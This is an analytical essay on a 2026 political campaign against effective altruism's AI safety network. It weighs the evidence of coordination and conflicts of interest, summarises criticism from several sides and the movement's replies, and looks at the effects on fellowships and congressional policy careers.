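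Most of these ties are real, and the forum society is better evidence than the forum account, which anyone can open, even a critic. But ties are so common in this field that a reader learns very little from finding one. Suppose a reporter checks each person for six kinds of tie, such as employers, donors, housemates and spouses, and 30% of people in AI safety have each kind. If the ties are independent, about 88% of people in the field have at least one. Real ties overlap, which lowers the figure, but the Review also counted friends of friends, which raises it. A shared funder is especially unsurprising because Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's philanthropic money.

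Some of the Review's links are weaker than they appear. It connects Page Hedley, who helps lead another group that supported the letter, to Sam Bankman-Fried through a former employer, Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But Hedley was a director there from 2024, more than a year after the fund collapsed. His colleague Steven Adler once worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so that job is poor evidence of a plot to slow it down. The Review also says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is a co-founder, and Max Tegmark has long been its president.

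The best evidence concerns Coxon's publicity. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Somebody had probably told them to expect it, though they could also have looked for him after reading the interview. The Review may well be right that the announcement was planned, but people who leave a famous company to make an accusation often arrange an interview first. The Review reports no tie between Coxon himself and effective altruism, and no evidence that anybody in the movement encouraged him to resign.

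Documents would be much better evidence of coordination. An investigator should look for emails like Jeff Alstott's from 2023 about his licensing proposal, or for invoices, shared drafts or talking points. Even documented coordination wouldn't be misconduct. The open letter named the groups that helped with it, and officials also coordinate when they repeat one slogan in the same week.

The Review would count as part of the administration's network under its own method. Peter Thiel founded the paper and co-founded Palantir, where Sankar works, and Sacks was one of the paper's editors as a student. These ties don't show that Sacks or anyone else asked the students for the article.

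The weaker charge, that effective altruists make use of a crisis, is better supported. After the November election, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had done more than anything else to win support in Congress. He urged people to draft legislation now to have it ready for the next "warning shot". He said this in public, and campaigners for gun control and border security prepare in the same way. Still, critics who expect the movement to be organised when the next incident happens will probably be right.

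### DataRepublican's map

After Coxon's thread, DataRepublican, a conservative investigator who publishes under that name, announced a map of the whole effective altruist network. By her account, right-wing influencers suspected a campaign, one of them followed the money to nonprofits such as METR, and others who traced it further kept finding the effective altruist label. Her account shows how quickly the search moved from a man's claim about his employer to who else knew whom. The links on such a map can help a reader work out whom to ask about a conflict of interest, but they don't show what passed between the people or groups they connect.

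She also attacked the philosophy. In her view, effective altruists only need to show that the probability of extinction isn't zero, because any chance of extinction, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs everything else. She thinks this is why they feel no need to explain how AI would kill anyone. She also thinks nobody can calculate future value this way, and that people who believe they can will end up justifying coercion.

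The Economist raised the same worry about tiny chances, but it is a weak objection to people who think the risk is large. Those people have also written at length about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Her prediction that they would be "just as scared" in a world without AI fits badly with the movement's history, because AI became a higher priority than global poverty only as the systems improved.

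### Criticism from the left and from The Economist

Left-wing critics accuse effective altruism of serving the people the White House says it is sabotaging. Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026) that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. She had no sympathy for the administration either, which she thought was hostile to both effectiveness and altruism.

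The two accusations can both be partly true, because effective altruists helped to start the leading AI companies and now want to slow them down. The charge of hoarding is the weaker part of Gyauch-Lewis's case, since the movement became known for asking rich people to give their money away. Her point about power is better, because a billionaire who chooses which problems deserve hundreds of millions of dollars has influence that no voter gave him, even if he chooses well.

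The Economist called the movement "admirable, but dangerous" in a leader that the Hindustan Times reprinted. It thought the officials' attacks were too crude, and complained that critics of AI doomerism would rather "play the nerd than the ball". But it worried that control of AI might give effective altruists great power, and that many of them in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with the technology. Effective altruists fear a machine that pursues one mistaken goal without limit, and The Economist saw no reason why a small group of people couldn't do the same.

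This criticism is better than the Review's because it doesn't depend on who is married to whom. Outsiders can also apply it by checking whether a proposal would give power to a company's founders or to inspectors whom an elected government can dismiss. Amodei's essay asks for government involvement, which counts in his favour, but he still runs one of the companies that would help set the pace.

### How effective altruists answered

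Peter Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In his syndicated article *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he replied that the memo's author had brought up his most controversial statements on unrelated subjects without giving his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced the movement. He also thought the memo exaggerated his importance. His objections are not easy to dismiss, because he has often said that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction from AI. He pointed out that people in the movement favoured addressing present suffering over long-term causes in a 2024 survey, though he accepted that opinion has since shifted towards AI. He did not mention that the most engaged members already favoured long-term causes in 2024.

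Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism responded more mildly, telling AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no official spokesperson, even if that sometimes means nobody tells its story.

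Members argued on the EA Forum about whether to reply. The conservative who had defended Humans First called the campaign the most serious public relations crisis in the movement's history, and asked why its big organisations seemed not to be reacting. Others thought a reply would only draw more attacks. One used visits to the movement's Wikipedia page as a rough gauge of attention, and found a smaller spike than after the fight over OpenAI's board in 2023, and a much smaller one than after FTX. The objection to this measure was that people who repeat a slogan on X don't usually look up the movement first. The Centre's media manager said her team was taking the matter seriously. Another member estimated that the Centre had spent only about 4% of its 2025 budget on communications and marketing, and wanted it to spend 10 or 15%.

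The argument soon turned to conservatives. A Canadian member wrote that Trump's movement was "basically the antithesis" of effective altruism, because it narrows the circle of people who matter while effective altruism widens it. The conservative replied that remarks like this had alienated people on the right from effective altruism. His complaint matters for the fellowships that place people in Republican offices, because effective altruism has so few right-leaning members.

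### Why people disown the label

Anthropic's leaders had distanced themselves from effective altruism well before September. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization." Dario Amodei says he isn't part of the movement.

These denials may be sincere. The movement has no membership roll to resign from, so someone who lost interest in 2018 can only say that the label no longer fits. The label also suggests views, on animals and future generations for example, that someone who worries about AI may not hold. One member in the forum debate said that the label had come to feel "like a liability", and that they wanted to be altruistic effectively without belonging to the group.

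Some people also have self-interested reasons to avoid the name "effective altruism". It was already embarrassing after the fraud at FTX, and the Pentagon has now made it partisan. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its investors won't want the president's allies to call it the headquarters of a cult. A fellow who hopes to work for a Republican senator has a similar incentive on a smaller scale.

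The result is bad for transparency. A hostile reporter can quote Alice's CV if it says she ran an EA group, or accuse her of hiding it if she leaves it out and he finds out. Leaving it out will often seem safer, since reporters never see most CVs. But as more people omit their EA ties, the ties that are discovered look more like concealment, and the people mapping them get a larger audience.

It would be more useful for people to disclose facts that others can check, such as who pays their salary, which AI companies they own shares in and whether a close relative works for one, than to declare whether they are effective altruists. People can't agree on what the term covers, and a government employer that asked would be setting a test of belief. Anthropic could reasonably say that it isn't an effective altruist organisation while also listing the early investors and family ties that connect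 it to the movement. A flat denial is less helpful because Amodei's personal and professional circle is, as AFP put it, "entwined" with the movement.

### What has happened to careers so far

None of the news reports on the campaign describes anyone losing a job, fellowship or placement since September because of a link to effective altruism. Nor do they describe a rule barring the movement's fellows from government or an official inquiry into one of its organisations. The nearest case is Collin Burns's removal from the federal AI testing centre, five months before the campaign. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) attributes his removal partly to his work for Anthropic.

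The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an office that rejects a candidate rarely explains why, and a fellow who suspects the reason may prefer not to tell a reporter. It is also too early to look for some effects, because Horizon will not match its 2027 fellows with host offices until April and May. If agencies have become unwilling to take Horizon fellows, the change seems most likely to appear at the Pentagon, where some of the programme's alumni work.

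Applications can't show much yet either, because Horizon's latest round and GovAI's winter round in London both closed before the slogan appeared. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), published in October, still invites people to apply for future rounds, as one would expect.

Robinson told AFP that the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at its New York conference in mid-October. The movement could be growing for reasons other than the attacks. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum*, participation in its programmes had already grown by 20 to 25% in 2025, so growth at that rate in late 2026 would continue the trend. Programmes could learn more about the attacks' effect by asking next year's applicants when they first heard of effective altruism, and by comparing the share who are conservative with the share in earlier years.

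### A new Congress and the demand for staff

The November election may affect policy careers more than the administration's campaign against effective altruism has. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, the Democrats will choose the committee chairs and hire most of the committees' staff. They have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the government's use of surveillance tools, and will need staff to prepare the questions.

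Democrats and Republicans in the House have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Trump can veto any of this, and on the current count Democrats are 31 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Wiblin therefore expects Congress to rely on hearings, the Senate's power to reject nominees, measures with wide support, and bills that a president finds hard to refuse, such as the defence budget. All of these take staff work, and a specialist who can tell whether a company's safety test measures anything would be useful in a hearing even if no AI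 law passes.

Fellows may find more openings in Congress over the next two years, while the agencies, which Trump still runs, become less welcoming. If most of the new openings are with Democrats, it will be harder for a programme like Horizon to keep a balance between the parties. Republican offices should still want fellows, since one of the new caucus's three leaders is a Texas Republican and several Republican senators have pushed for AI rules. But a Republican office that wants a specialist will have to decide whether free help from a Moskovitz-funded fellow is worth an attack from its own side.
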